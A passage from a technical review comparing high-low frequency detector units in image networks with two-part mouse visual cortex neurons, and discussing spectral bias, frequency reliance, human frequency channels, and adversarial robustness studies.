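| ResNetV2-50 | B2_U1_conv2 | 29% |

These are single units, not combinations chosen to imitate the ones in InceptionV1, and in each network they cover the full circle of orientations. A copy of AlexNet trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet also has some candidate detectors, in at least three orientations. The depths agree less exactly than the percentages suggest. AlexNet has only eight main layers, so 29% is the closest it can get to 33%, and the layers on either side of this one are more than 10 percentage points away.

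Repeating the factorization in AlexNet, ResNetV2-50 and InceptionV3 (a different Inception model from the one in the table) produced one factor with a fine feature visualization and one with a coarse visualization in each network. The two factors' spatial weights were close to mirror images, but NMF tends to produce mirrored weights anyway, so the evidence here comes mainly from the visualizations. The tuning curves that support the frequency labels come from InceptionV1.

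In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues also show examples from VGG19, but they call their evidence for recurrence across networks "anecdotal". The 2021 article covers more networks and includes their circuits, but still presents selected examples and doesn't count how often the family appears when a network is retrained from scratch.

A separate group, Entezari and Bair (2019), had found such units in AlexNet before either article appeared. In *Artiphysiology reveals visual preferences underlying V4-like blur selectivity*, they started from recordings in area V4 of the macaque cortex, where some neurons respond more strongly to slightly blurred shapes than to sharp ones. They showed AlexNet 362 simple shapes at seven levels of blur, then searched 50,000 photographs for the patches that excited and suppressed each unit most.

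The shapes were a poor test for units that respond most strongly to a border between blurred and sharp regions, called blur-contrast boundary units. Blurring an entire shape raises such a unit's response on one side of the border and lowers it on the other, so the two effects can cancel. A full-field grating would have the same problem. Of the 256 units in AlexNet's second convolutional layer, 28 had a higher average response at an intermediate level of blur than at either extreme, and seven met a stricter criterion. Only one of those seven, unit 41, responded most strongly to a border between blurred and sharp regions. Others, such as unit 118, responded most strongly to blur across the whole receptive field.

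Entezari and Bair therefore inspected all 256 units by eye. They judged that 36 (14%) were mainly selective for such borders and that another 16 were partly so. The fifteen detectors in InceptionV1 make up 6% of their layer. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, since each depends on which units an observer counts as detectors, but both suggest that these detectors aren't isolated cases.

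They also recorded each unit's output before the ReLU, where negative values survive, so they could see directly what suppresses a unit, which the InceptionV1 work could not. The patches that most suppressed unit 41 were mirror images of its preferred ones, with texture at the lower left and blurred or blank regions at the upper right. These patches correspond to the toy detector's output of −8, which the ReLU in InceptionV1 turns into 0. The preferred texture could also have many orientations, which matches the behaviour of the HF-factor.

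In AlexNet, too, the units responded to more than frequency. Unit 41's preferred patches tended to run from light to dark, and another unit in the group preferred small red targets against a whitish, featureless field. Entezari and Bair also found it hard to tell whether units preferred blurred regions or blank ones, both of which the label "low frequency" covers.

Both groups explain the detectors by the way people take photographs. Many ImageNet pictures of birds and insects show a sharp animal against a blurred background, so the border between the two helps locate the animal. This probably explains some of why the detectors are useful, but they also respond to brushed metal and watermarks, so they detect more than differences in focus. Entezari and Bair expected similar units to exist in the visual cortex, and some neuroscientists told Olah's group that they expected high-low frequency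 detectors there too. Neuroscience News' *AI Models Predict New Vision Mechanisms in Real Brains* has since reported two-part neurons in mice that respond to differences in texture or spatial frequency.

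## Neurons in mouse visual cortex that respond to frequency differences

*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran et al., 2026) describes mouse neurons whose receptive fields have two parts. One part responds to a texture however it is shifted, and the other responds only to one particular pattern. The study began as a search for invariances, which are changes to an image that leave a neuron's response nearly the same. For example, complex cells respond similarly to a grating whatever its phase. Gratings can't reveal every kind of invariance, so the team used a model of each neuron to generate the test images. The two parts also turned out to differ in spatial frequency, although most of the evidence for this comes from the model rather than the animals.

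### From recordings to synthetic images

On the first day of the experiment, awake mice looked at 5,100 greyscale ImageNet photographs for half a second each. A microscope recorded calcium signals, which rise when a neuron fires, from thousands of excitatory neurons in layers 2 and 3 of their primary visual cortex (V1). Overnight, the team trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's response. On the second day, they showed the same neurons images synthesised with the network.

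The network has three convolutional layers shared by all neurons and a separate set of output weights for each neuron. Smaller networks correct for eye movements, running and pupil size. The team tested the predictions on 100 held-back photographs, each of which the mice had seen ten times. They divided the correlation between predicted and recorded responses by the highest correlation that noise in the recordings would allow. The median ratio was 0.71 across 33,714 neurons in 14 mice. Its square is 0.50, so for the median neuron the model accounts for about half of the variation that a perfect model could predict. The model performs as well as other leading models of mouse V1, but there is still plenty of room for error about what a neuron prefers, which is why the second day matters.

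For each neuron, the team first generated a best image, using feature visualization with the mean brightness and contrast held constant. They then made 20 copies, added different noise to each, and adjusted the pixels to minimise

$$L = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20}\max\!\left(0.85-\frac{r_i}{r_{\text{best}}},\,0\right)-\lambda\,\min_{i\neq j} d(I_i,I_j)$$

Here $r_i$ is the predicted response to image $I_i$, and $d$ is the pixel-by-pixel distance between two images inside the receptive field. The first term penalises any image that falls below 85% of the best image's predicted response. The second rewards distance between the two most similar images in the set, because rewarding the average distance could produce a few tight clusters. The team tried many values of $\lambda$ and kept the largest that left every image above 85%. They call the results varied exciting inputs, which this report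 shortens to "varied images". The method adapts the one that Cadena had used on network units.

In a test on simulated cells, the 20 images were, as expected, nearly identical Gabor patches for simple cells and Gabor patches with the same frequency and orientation but different phases for complex cells. The team then built a diversity index on which an ideal simple cell scores 0 and an ideal complex cell scores 1. Real neurons' scores were spread continuously between the two. Some neurons resembled simple cells and a few resembled complex cells. Others responded to any crop of a texture across the whole receptive field, and many responded to such crops in only one part of it.

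In 500 neurons from eight mice, the varied images produced on average 75% of the response to the best image, somewhat less than the 85% that the model predicted. Similarity to the best image in pixels does not explain this response. Random alterations of the best image and photographs were both closer to it in pixels, yet they produced only 55% and 63% of the response to the varied images. The differences among the varied images were also large enough for a mouse to see. A classifier using the activity of the whole V1 population could tell two of a neuron's varied images apart with a median accuracy of 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

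### The two-part receptive field

To describe the two parts exactly, the team built images from the formula

$$I = m_V\,T + m_F\,I_{\text{best}}$$

The mask $m_V$ selects the variable part of the receptive field, which the team filled with a random crop of a synthesised texture $T$. The mask $m_F$ selects the rest, which kept the content of the best image. The team located the variable part by finding the pixels that differed most across the 20 varied images. They tried several sizes, synthesised a texture for each, and chose the size that best balanced strong responses and variety. For comparison, they also made full-texture images, in which the texture fills the whole receptive field.

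All the figures in this table are responses recorded in mice.

| Images | Response | Relative to |
|---|---|---|
| Two-part images | 86% | Varied images |
| Full-texture images | 31% | Varied images |
| Best image with the fixed part removed | 74% | Best image |
| Best image with the variable part removed | 33% | Best image |
| Two-part images with a random photograph in the fixed part | 55% | Two-part images |
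| Two-part images with another neuron's texture | 74% | Two-part images |

The gap between 86% and 31% is the main evidence for a division, because a neuron that simply responded to a texture would respond well to both kinds of image. The texture matters more than the fixed pattern, since removing it reduces the response far more. A wrong pattern in the fixed part seems to be worse than none (55% against 74%), which suggests that it suppresses the neuron. But this comparison is rough, because the two figures have different baselines and the masks left some of the "removed" content visible. The neuron still responds fairly well to another neuron's texture, so the exact texture may matter less than its general kind.

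These averages lean toward neurons that tolerate a lot of variation, because in nine of the 14 mice the team picked neurons from the more tolerant half. In the other five, they picked at random from the neurons that responded reliably and that the model predicted well, which were about 79% of those available. The findings also held in these five mice.

The team also checked for artefacts. Calcium imaging can mix signals from neighbouring cells, which might make a neuron with one preference look as if it has two. Electrode recordings from six other mice gave similar results, although the best model of those recordings reused layers trained on the calcium data. Models trained on trials with small or large eye movements produced the same two parts. An earlier version of the study, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2025), also gives figures for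 a rival model in which the texture and the fixed pattern overlap completely. That model's images reached 88% of the two-part images' predicted response but only 75% of their variety.

The study says that "many" neurons are bipartite, meaning that their receptive fields have two parts, but gives no count. Its "bipartite invariance index" measures how well a neuron's response holds up as the texture takes over more of the receptive field. The median index is 0.53 for simulated simple cells, 0.65 for mouse neurons and 0.87 for simulated complex cells. Complex cells score highest even though their receptive fields aren't divided, so the index alone doesn't show how many neurons are bipartite.

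### Frequency differences between the parts

The team ran the frequency tests on the model only, using 1,200 randomly selected neurons from six mice.

Each part is too small for a precise frequency measurement, so the team compared the whole two-part image with a copy in which more of the texture replaced the fixed pattern. If the copy had a higher median frequency, the texture was finer than the pattern it replaced. The copy's median frequency was higher for about 77% of neurons (76.5% in the study's text and 77.0% in a figure caption) and lower for about 5%. Simulated simple and complex cells showed only marginal differences, so the synthesis method alone doesn't create the bias. This is the best-supported of the frequency results, because the mice did respond strongly to two-part images.

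The result was weaker for photographs. The team put 10,000 crops of bird photographs into one part of each receptive field, left the best image in the other part, and correlated each crop's median frequency with the predicted response. Finer content in the fixed part lowered the response of 79.1% of neurons, with a median correlation of −0.14. Finer content in the variable part raised the response of 64.8%, with a median of 0.09. The directions agree with the 77% figure, but correlations of this size account for only about 2% and 1% of the variation, so frequency alone is a poor guide to how strongly these neurons respond to a photograph. This is partly because median frequency ignores orientation and phase, and a random crop will rarely contain the specific pattern that the fixed part responds to.

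The boundary tests used 11,788 bird photographs with hand-labelled outlines. For each neuron, the team found the 100 crops with the highest predicted response. In 51.4% of neurons, the variable part covered the bird and the fixed part covered the background more closely than in random crops, while 4.9% showed the reverse.

A bird differs from its background in many ways, so the team then replaced both with gratings and kept only the outline. They made two million images of each of four kinds: a single grating, and two gratings that differ only in orientation, only in frequency, or in both. For 99.1% of neurons, the image with the highest predicted response contained a boundary. The gratings differed only in frequency for 39.2% of neurons, only in orientation for 21.6%, and in both for 38.3%. Most simulated cells responded most strongly to a single grating (83.3% of simple cells and 75% of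 complex cells).

The 99.1% is less dramatic than it sounds, because three of the four kinds of image contain a boundary and a random choice would give 75%. A random choice would give frequency differences and orientation differences 50% of the time each. The actual figures are 77.5% and 59.9%, so the preference for frequency differences is clearer. The simulated cells are the best evidence that the test doesn't favour boundaries by design. However, the percentages count only which kind of image produced the strongest response, and a neuron might respond almost as strongly to another kind.

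The variable part also followed the finer grating, whether that was on the bird or the background. In 66.4% of neurons, it overlapped more with the bird when the bird had the finer grating, and in 23.4% it overlapped less.

Real neurons may not behave this way, because the model may not predict responses to gratings well. It learned from photographs, and its predictions for the best and varied images correlated at about 0.75 with the recorded responses. Gratings inside bird outlines are a different kind of image, and the team didn't show them to the mice. In the University of Göttingen's press release, Andreas Tolias, who co-wrote the study, mentions texture and spatial frequency together, but the recordings support only the claim about texture. The claim about frequency is still mostly a prediction, which the team could test by showing each neuron its best frequency boundary and its best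 single grating.

A "high" frequency for a mouse is also much lower than for a person. The finer gratings had 0.06 to 0.17 cycles per degree, or one cycle every 15.6 to 5.8 degrees, and the coarser ones went down to 0.02 cycles per degree. Even the finest grating is more than 15 times coarser than the stripes people are most sensitive to. According to *Flow stimuli reveal ecologically appropriate responses in mouse visual cortex*, few mouse neurons respond above 0.5 cycles per degree in tests based on spatial frequency. The model's images don't reach that limit. They are 64 pixels wide and span about 124 degrees, so the finest stripes along a row have 0.26 cycles per degree. Any preference for finer detail would not show up in the synthetic images.

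### Comparison with high-low frequency detectors

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* ended by suggesting that frequency detection might be common in natural vision as well as in networks. Ding's team write in their discussion that the two parts closely parallel those of the network units and may be a shared way of detecting boundaries. The abstract of the 2025 version went further, suggesting that "universal visual representations govern both biological and artificial systems", but the published abstract omits this claim. Neither version includes an experiment on network units, so the parallel rests on comparing a description of the neurons with a description of the units.

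Both descriptions centre on a preference for fine detail beside coarse content. The clearest difference is that the mouse neurons are described as preferring a fixed pattern on the coarse side, while a high-low frequency detector doesn't require an exact pattern on either side. The mouse study's closest equivalent to such a detector is a control model with a separate texture in each part. The predicted response to its images was only 69% of that to the two-part images, so the mouse neurons seem to need something more specific on the coarse side.

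Some of that difference may come from the size of the receptive fields. The team estimated that Gabor windows matching the neurons would have standard deviations of 4.4 to 10.9 degrees. If each window extends two standard deviations on either side of its centre, half of it is about 9 to 22 degrees across, while one cycle of the coarser gratings spans 16 to 58 degrees. The coarse part therefore often holds less than a full cycle, and shifting the pattern can turn a light patch into a dark one. A neuron that is sensitive to brightness on its coarse side would then appear to require a fixed pattern there. Entezari and Bair's unit 41 in AlexNet also had a brightness preference. Generating 20 varied images for each of the fifteen InceptionV1 detectors would show whether their coarse sides stay fixed too.

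The two cases also differ in how widespread the preference is. High-low frequency detectors look like a small, distinct family within their layer. In the mouse model, about three quarters of randomly selected neurons had a finer variable part, and the neurons varied continuously, with no gap between a two-part group and the rest. That looks more like a general bias in this part of the cortex than a specialised detector. This difference may be partly due to method, since people picked out the network units by eye and could have missed weaker cases.

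Nobody has traced a circuit for the mouse neurons like the one behind the detectors. Ding's team examined 706 connected pairs of neurons in MICrONS, a dataset that combines recordings from mouse visual cortex with an electron-microscope map of its connections. On average, the receiving neuron scored 0.16 higher on the diversity index than the sending neuron, compared with 0.14 higher in pairs that came close enough to connect but didn't. This small difference fits the idea that tolerant neurons combine input from less tolerant ones, but it doesn't show whether a two-part neuron has separate fine and coarse inputs. Answering that would require tracing many inputs to the same receiving neuron, and these pairs came from only 19 sending neurons.

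It is also uncertain how far the result extends beyond mice. *On sources to variabilities of simple cells in the primary visual cortex* (2025) interprets earlier work on best images as evidence that complex features arise earlier in the visual pathway in mice than in primates. If so, the primate equivalent of a two-part V1 neuron might lie in a later area, such as V4, where Entezari and Bair found blur-selective neurons. Ding's team cite experiments in which people tended to see the finer of two regions as the object. This matches the bias in the mouse model but does not show how single neurons respond.

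The closest related recordings in primates come from Karantzas and colleagues (2026), who studied both macaques and mice. They found neurons that one set of features activates strongly and another activates only weakly. The neurons' responses changed roughly in proportion as images moved from one set to the other. An earlier version of the study, *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, describes the mouse recordings, which covered V1 and two areas beyond it. However, the two sets of features appear in different images, not side by side in one receptive field, so the study doesn't test whether macaque neurons respond to a boundary between fine and coarse detail.

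## The frequency tuning of a unit and the frequency reliance of a network

A unit is tuned for frequency if it responds more strongly to gratings of some frequencies than of others. A network's frequency reliance is how much its classifications depend on a given frequency band of the image. The frequency that a unit prefers doesn't determine which frequencies the network needs to label a photograph. Spectral bias is different from both, and means that networks fit slowly varying functions before quickly varying ones during training. In this case, "frequency" describes the function that the network learns, meaning how rapidly its output changes as its input changes.

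*Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021) calls the frequency of an image "input (image) frequency" and the frequency of a learned function "response frequency". It also uses "frequency principle" for the tendency to learn low frequencies before high ones in either sense, which makes the two senses easy to confuse.

### Why none of the three implies another

Suppose a network labels a picture "dog" if the score $10c + 0.1h$ is above 5, and "cat" otherwise, where $c$ is the response of a unit tuned to coarse patterns, $h$ is the response of a unit tuned to fine ones, and both lie between 0 and 1. Removing all the fine detail from a picture lowers the score by at most 0.1, so the label changes only if the score was within 0.1 of the threshold. If the weight on $h$ were 10 instead, the second unit would have the same tuning curve, but removing the fine detail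 could lower the score by as much as 10.

A network can also rely most on a frequency other than the one its units are most sensitive to. The kernel $[1, 0, -1]$ is most sensitive to a wavelength of 4 pixels, but coarser waves contribute more to its output for a typical photograph because they are stronger. A 16-pixel wave contributes about 3.1, compared with 2 for a 4-pixel wave. A network built entirely from such units could therefore depend more on 16-pixel patterns than on 4-pixel ones.

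To separate spectral bias from both, it helps to have a function with two adjustable frequencies. Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, used

$$S(X) = \alpha\big(1 + \sin(2\pi f\,\langle X, V\rangle)\big)$$

where $X$ is an image, $V$ is a grating of fixed total energy and $\alpha$ sets the size of the output. The term $\langle X,V\rangle$ is the sum of the pixel-by-pixel products of the two, and measures how strongly the image contains the grating. The grating has an image frequency. The number $f$ is the function frequency: how many times the output rises and falls as the match increases by one.

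If $V$ is the finest possible set of stripes and $f$ is small, the output depends only on the finest detail in the image but changes slowly. If $V$ is a single broad wave and $f$ is large, the output changes rapidly but doesn't depend on fine detail. A preference for slowly varying functions therefore doesn't imply a preference for coarse image content.

### Spectral bias

The best-known demonstration that networks learn low frequencies first used no images. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a network to take a single number between 0 and 1 and output the sum of ten sine waves, with 5 to 50 cycles over that range. The network fitted the low-frequency waves first, even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest, so the order did not simply follow the size of the error. Random changes to the trained weights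 also damaged the high-frequency waves more than the low-frequency ones.

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its Fourier spectrum falls off as a power of frequency. As a result, the rate at which training corrects the error at frequency $k$ falls at least as fast as $1/k$.

They also tested the idea on two classes of handwritten digits by adding a wave $\sin(k\lVert x\rVert)$ to the target labels. Low-frequency waves harmed performance on held-out digits. High-frequency waves hardly affected the best score reached during training, because the network learned the digits before it learned the wave. Although the inputs are images, the frequency here is how fast the wave varies with $\lVert x\rVert$, not a spatial frequency in the image. $\lVert x\rVert$ is the square root of the summed squared pixel values, which depends on how much ink a digit has and not on how fine its strokes are. *Lecture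 notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) still uses the term in this sense.

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues extended the label-noise test to the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and again found that networks learned slowly varying noise most easily. They also tracked each network's output along straight paths between pairs of test images. The outputs of more accurate networks varied more slowly between images of the same class and more rapidly between images of different classes.

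Fridovich-Keil and colleagues then kept $f$ fixed and changed the grating $V$. The network learned label noise most readily along gratings of low, but not zero, image frequency. So image frequency and function frequency are connected in practice, at least for these photographs. They leave the cause open, but one possible cause they suggest is the data. Photographs differ from one another much more in coarse content than in fine content, so noise that depends on a fine grating barely varies across the dataset and gives the network little to fit. Other possible causes are the density of training examples along coarse directions and the convolutional architecture.

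### Three ways to measure reliance

Researchers measure a network's reliance on a frequency band by removing the band from test images, by adding noise to it, or by finding the smallest perturbations that change the predicted label and computing the Fourier spectrum of those perturbations. The three methods can disagree even for a very simple network.

Suppose the network's score is a weighted sum of the amplitudes of one coarse and one fine pattern, $s = w_c a_c + w_f a_f$, with weights $w_c = 1$ and $w_f = 2$. The fine pattern is three octaves above the coarse one, so if amplitude falls as $1/f$, a typical image might have $a_c = 8$ and $a_f = 1$.

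| Measurement | Coarse band | Fine band |
|---|---|---|
| Change in score when the band is removed | 8 | 2 |
| Spread in score from noise with a standard deviation of 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Share of power in the most effective small perturbation | 20% | 80% |

The last row follows because, among perturbations with the same total energy, the one that changes a weighted sum most is proportional to the weights. Power is proportional to the square of amplitude, so an amplitude ratio of 1 to 2 is a power ratio of 1 to 4.

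Filtering makes this look like a low-frequency network because it measures the weights multiplied by what the image contains. Noise and perturbations make it look like a high-frequency network because they measure the weights alone. Both descriptions are correct, but they describe different quantities. Real networks are more complicated because their effective weights change from image to image, and a filtered photograph may look unlike anything in the training set. Subramanian and colleagues note that filtering and noise also give different results in people.

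### High-frequency bias

Around 2020, several groups proposed that convolutional networks depend on fine patterns that people can't see, and that this explains both the networks' accuracy and their vulnerability to adversarial perturbations. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) split CIFAR-10 images into low and high frequency bands at a chosen radius in the frequency plane. Their paper, *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, shows eight test images that ResNet-18 classified correctly from the high band and wrongly from the low band. To a person, the low band looked almost identical to the original and the high band was barely visible.

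Those eight images prove that such cases exist, but Wang's team selected them, so they can't be used to estimate how common such cases are. The team also split the frequencies at 12 cycles per image (cpi) in images 32 pixels wide, so the high band contained only wavelengths under 2.7 pixels.

The same paper reports a more systematic test of networks trained on one frequency band alone and then shown complete images. Guessing would give 10% accuracy.

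| Cut-off (cpi) | Trained on the low band | Trained on the high band |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

All eight networks reached at least 93% accuracy on their own training images, so they could fit the high band, but what they learned from it hardly transferred. Wang and colleagues concluded that coarse content generalises much better. But the comparison disadvantages the high band more than is apparent, because the complete test images contain strong coarse content that those networks were not trained to ignore. Other researchers had trained networks on high frequencies alone and obtained reasonable accuracy.

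Wang's team also looked at which frequencies the network learned first. With correct labels, the network could classify about 40% of heavily low-passed training images after one pass through the data. With shuffled labels, it showed no preference for either frequency band. The architecture was the same both times, so the preference for coarse image content depended on how that content related to the labels, a dependence that Rahaman's mechanism doesn't by itself predict.

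A year later, Abello, Hirata and Wang, in *Dissecting the High-Frequency Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, objected that most studies had chosen the boundary between low and high frequencies by intuition. They divided the spectrum into bands of equal energy, five for small images and ten for larger ones, and removed one band at a time. They trained three families of network on four datasets and recorded how far accuracy fell.

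The results depended heavily on the dataset. Middle and upper bands mattered most for CIFAR-10 and for photographs of house numbers, while lower bands mattered more for faces and for a nine-class version of ImageNet. Architecture changed the size of the effect but not its shape, and depth made little difference. In every dataset, accuracy fell most per unit of squared pixel change in the middle to high bands, and the researchers suggested that "mid-frequency bias" would be a better name.

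Equal-energy bands have a drawback too, because they are wide at high frequencies. If energy falls with frequency at the ImageNet rate given earlier, the highest-frequency tenth of the energy in a 160-pixel image covers everything above roughly 22 to 27 cpi. A single band would then contain the whole 28 to 56 cpi region, where people are most sensitive to noise.

### The human frequency channel

Subramanian and colleagues gave 14 people and 76 networks the same noise test. Each sorted grey, low-contrast ImageNet photographs into 16 categories, such as "bear" and "bicycle". The photographs had either no noise or noise in one of seven octave-wide frequency bands, at one of four strengths. For each band, they found the noise strength that reduced accuracy to 50%, and then fitted a bell curve to the seven results. They call this curve the observer's channel.

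The human channel was 1.00 octave wide at half its height, similar to earlier estimates for gratings and letters. The narrowest network channel, in a vision transformer, was 2.30 octaves wide, and the widest was 5.98. The paper summarises this as two to four times the human width, but the widest channel was about six times as wide. It covered nearly the whole range tested, so noise in almost any band disrupted that network.

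The human figure is not precise to two decimal places. The noise bands were an octave apart, so only the bands at 28 and 56 cpi lie high on a curve this narrow, and two points are too few to determine its width exactly. They are enough to show that the curve is much narrower than the networks' channels.

The team then tested whether a network's channel predicts its robustness, or how hard it is to fool. Among ten copies of ResNet-50 with increasing amounts of adversarial training (training on perturbed images), those with wider, less human-like channels tended to be more robust. The channel's width, centre and sensitivity together accounted for 66% of the variation in robustness among these networks. The network with the widest channel had only the third-strongest level of training, so the relationship doesn't hold at the strongest levels.

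Networks with narrower channels had a stronger tendency to classify by shape when shape and texture conflicted, as in a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin. Channel width alone accounted for 29% of the variation between networks in this tendency.

Kong and colleagues found that adversarial training shifted the preferences of units toward middle frequencies. In Subramanian's networks, adversarial training made the network as a whole rely on a wider range of frequencies. The two studies examined different networks and layers, but their results are compatible because a unit's tuning and a network's reliance are different properties.

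### Heatmaps from 150 models

In a short conference abstract, Garity, Fel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Frequency in Shaping Features from Artificial Vision Models*, compared more than 150 models with a fourth measure. Attribution methods produce a heatmap of the pixels that most influenced a model's answer. The team took the Fourier transform of each heatmap and calculated its average frequency, weighting each frequency $\omega$ by its share of the energy, $\bar E(\omega)$:

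$$\Lambda = \sum_\omega \omega\,\bar E(\omega)$$

Models with higher ImageNet accuracy had lower scores, and transformers tended to score lower than convolutional networks of equal accuracy. The abstract plots the trend but gives no correlation coefficient.

Garity's team read this as growing reliance on low-frequency features, but a heatmap's frequency can differ from the frequency of the content the model uses. If a model recognises a dog from the texture of its fur, and every part of the fur matters equally, the heatmap is one smooth, low-frequency blob even though the model is using fine detail. The survey therefore shows that more accurate models spread their attention over larger, smoother regions, but not whether they use coarser patterns.

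In a second experiment, the team swapped the phase spectra of pairs of photographs and checked which photograph's label each model gave. More accurate models more often gave the label of the photograph that supplied the phase, though the best reached only about half of human performance.

### Networks aligned with brain data

If relying on certain bands makes a network robust, then training a network to rely on them should make it robust. Shao, Ren and colleagues tested this directly in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (preprint, May 2026).

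Shao's group had previously trained networks to classify photographs while representing them similarly to one of seven regions of the human visual cortex, as measured by brain scans. The regions ranged from V1 to the temporal-occipital area (TO), which lies late in the pathway for recognising objects. Networks guided by later regions resisted adversarial attacks better than those guided by earlier ones. Control networks guided by random noise, or by brain responses to the wrong photographs, were less robust than networks guided by the correct responses.

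One explanation was that brain data steer networks toward low frequencies, and another was that the data steer them toward the human channel. To find which bands each network relied on, the team generated perturbations that changed each pixel by at most 4/255 of the brightness range. They kept the roughly 1,900 per network that turned a correct answer into a wrong one, and calculated the share of the perturbations' power in each band. The table gives the rank correlation between a network's change in that share and its gain in robustness, both relative to an ordinary network.

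| Band (cpi) | Correlation with robustness |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

The correlation of 0.98 is across ten networks, seven guided and three controls, so the two rankings differ by only about two swaps of adjacent networks. Other attack methods and strengths gave similar spectra.

These correlations are less independent than they look, because the shares add up to 100%. A network with a smaller share of its power in the top octave must have a larger share elsewhere. Also, many properties could change as the guiding region moves from V1 to TO, and each would correlate with robustness across the same ten networks.

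The team therefore trained new networks to rely on chosen bands. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they scrambled the phases outside the target band:

$$\phi' = \angle\!\left(M e^{j\phi} + (1-M)\,e^{j\phi_r}\right)$$

Here $\phi$ is the original phase at some frequency, $\phi_r$ is a random phase, and $\angle$ takes the angle of the result. The mask $M$ is 1 where the image keeps its phase and 0 where the phase becomes random. The amplitudes stay the same, so every band keeps its energy, but patterns outside the target band no longer indicate the object.

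One mask kept the human channel, and another kept only frequencies below 3.5 cpi. Two more were based on blurs used in earlier studies, including Jang and Tong's, and kept low frequencies along with part of the human channel. The milder of these two, based on a blur with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels, has a value of 0.5 at 28 cpi and 0.06 at 56 cpi.

All the networks were copies of ResNet-18 with 50 object classes, and each condition had five training runs. The perturbation spectra confirmed that reliance had risen in the targeted bands. Robustness did not follow:

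- Training toward the human channel made networks less robust than ordinary training, and a stronger dose made them worse still.
- Training toward the human channel and frequencies below 3.5 cpi together also reduced robustness, although the combination resembled the profile of the brain-guided networks most closely.
- Training toward low frequencies left robustness unchanged or slightly improved. One sentence in the methods section contradicts even this, since it describes all the frequency-trained networks as comparable to or below the baseline.

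A separate comparison used the same training recipe as the brain-guided networks. A network trained toward frequencies below 3.5 cpi shifted its reliance toward low frequencies about twice as far as the guided networks did, but it did not outperform any of them. A network trained with the strongest mixture of blur masks shifted up to four times as far. It was only as robust as the network guided by the lateral occipital area, whose low-frequency reliance had hardly changed.

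The opposite manipulation also gave little evidence that robustness depends on the human channel. Scrambling only that channel's frequencies during training reduced robustness, but scrambling only the frequencies below 3.5 cpi reduced it more.

The printed formula for the human-channel mask centres it at 4.5 on a scale of $\log_2$ cpi, which is about 23 cpi and outside the intended band. On Subramanian's scale, which counts octaves from 1.75 cpi, 4.5 is 40 cpi, the middle of the band. The team more likely used Subramanian's scale, because reliance rose where they intended, but this needs checking against their public code.

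The main problem for explanations in terms of frequency is that reliance and robustness were almost perfectly correlated, yet training networks to change their reliance did not produce the robustness that the correlation predicted. Shao and colleagues suggest that frequency training teaches a network which frequencies to use but not which features to extract from them. The outline of a cat and the weave of a carpet can occupy the same octave, so two networks with identical reliance profiles may use different patterns within it. Consistent with this, the frequency-trained networks' representations of photographs were barely closer to human brain activity than an ordinary network's.

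The experiment doesn't rule out a contribution from frequency. Phase scrambling fills the untargeted bands with meaningless texture, so it changes more than which frequencies the network relies on. This texture may have caused some of the damage in the human-channel condition. The robustness score also combines resistance to attack with ordinary accuracy, since it adds up how many attacked images the network still classifies correctly.

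The team also raise the possibility that the tuning of individual units matters. They shifted the whole network's frequency reliance, whereas a region of cortex contains neurons with many different frequency preferences. Earlier researchers had improved robustness by placing a fixed blurring layer in front of a network, but such a layer also changes the gradients that an attack uses, which makes the improvement hard to interpret.

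### Training on blurred images

Blur removes fine detail without adding anything, and people have plenty of experience seeing it. Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023), in *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, trained AlexNet on 16 object categories using sharp images, blurred images, an equal mix of both, or blurred images followed by sharp ones. The main blur had a standard deviation of 4 pixels, which leaves less than 1% of the amplitude at 28 cpi, so almost no signal remains in the human channel.

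Noise in the 28 to 56 cpi band disrupts human recognition, but people still coped well with blurred photographs, so they can manage without the band when it is absent. The network trained on a mix of blurred and sharp images also handled blur well. The network trained only on sharp images failed under strong blur. The network trained on blurred images first and sharp images later did little better, so early experience with blur was not enough.

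The network trained on the mix resembled people less in other ways. It was still worse than they were at recognising images restricted to a high-frequency band, and its preference for shape over texture rose only slightly.

A network could handle both sharp and blurred images by developing a separate set of units for each. To test this, Yoshihara and colleagues correlated each layer's responses to sharp and blurred photographs. For two versions of the same photograph, the correlation in the first layer was 0.76 after training on sharp images and 0.84 after training on a mix of sharp and blurred images. Through the later convolutional layers, the correlation gradually fell in the network trained on sharp images but stayed high in the network trained on the mix. The mixed training had therefore produced features that sharp and blurred versions share.

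These layers did not group different photographs of the same kind of object. The correlation between a sharp photograph of one dog and a blurred photograph of another was near zero throughout the convolutional layers and rose only in the final layers, which combine information from the whole image.

The shared features were also only partly general. A network trained without blurred images of one category recognised 19% of that category's blurred test images, compared with 78% for the other categories and about 6% for guessing. When training left out the blurred images of half the categories, accuracy on blurred images from those categories fell to 5%.

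Yoshihara's team repeated the training with VOneNet, whose first layer is a fixed bank of Gabor filters at several frequencies, modelled on V1. Training can't change the tuning of these units, so the first-layer correlation was the same whichever images the network was trained on. In the following layers, the correlation was higher after mixed training, and the effects on recognition were similar to those in the ordinary AlexNet. Two networks with identical frequency tuning in their first layer therefore relied on different parts of the spectrum, because their later layers used the same filters differently.

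## When frequency is the right description of a unit

The formula for each first-layer filter in VOneNet includes a frequency, so these filters are frequency filters by design. Calling a trained unit a frequency filter is a hypothesis, and a tuning curve that peaks at a high frequency supports only part of it.

Circuits researchers had the same problem with curves. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, asked what exactly people claim when they say that a unit detects curves, and suspected that some disagreements came from people making different claims. "This unit responds to high spatial frequency" can be broken down in the same way:

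- At equal contrast, it responds more to high frequencies than to others.
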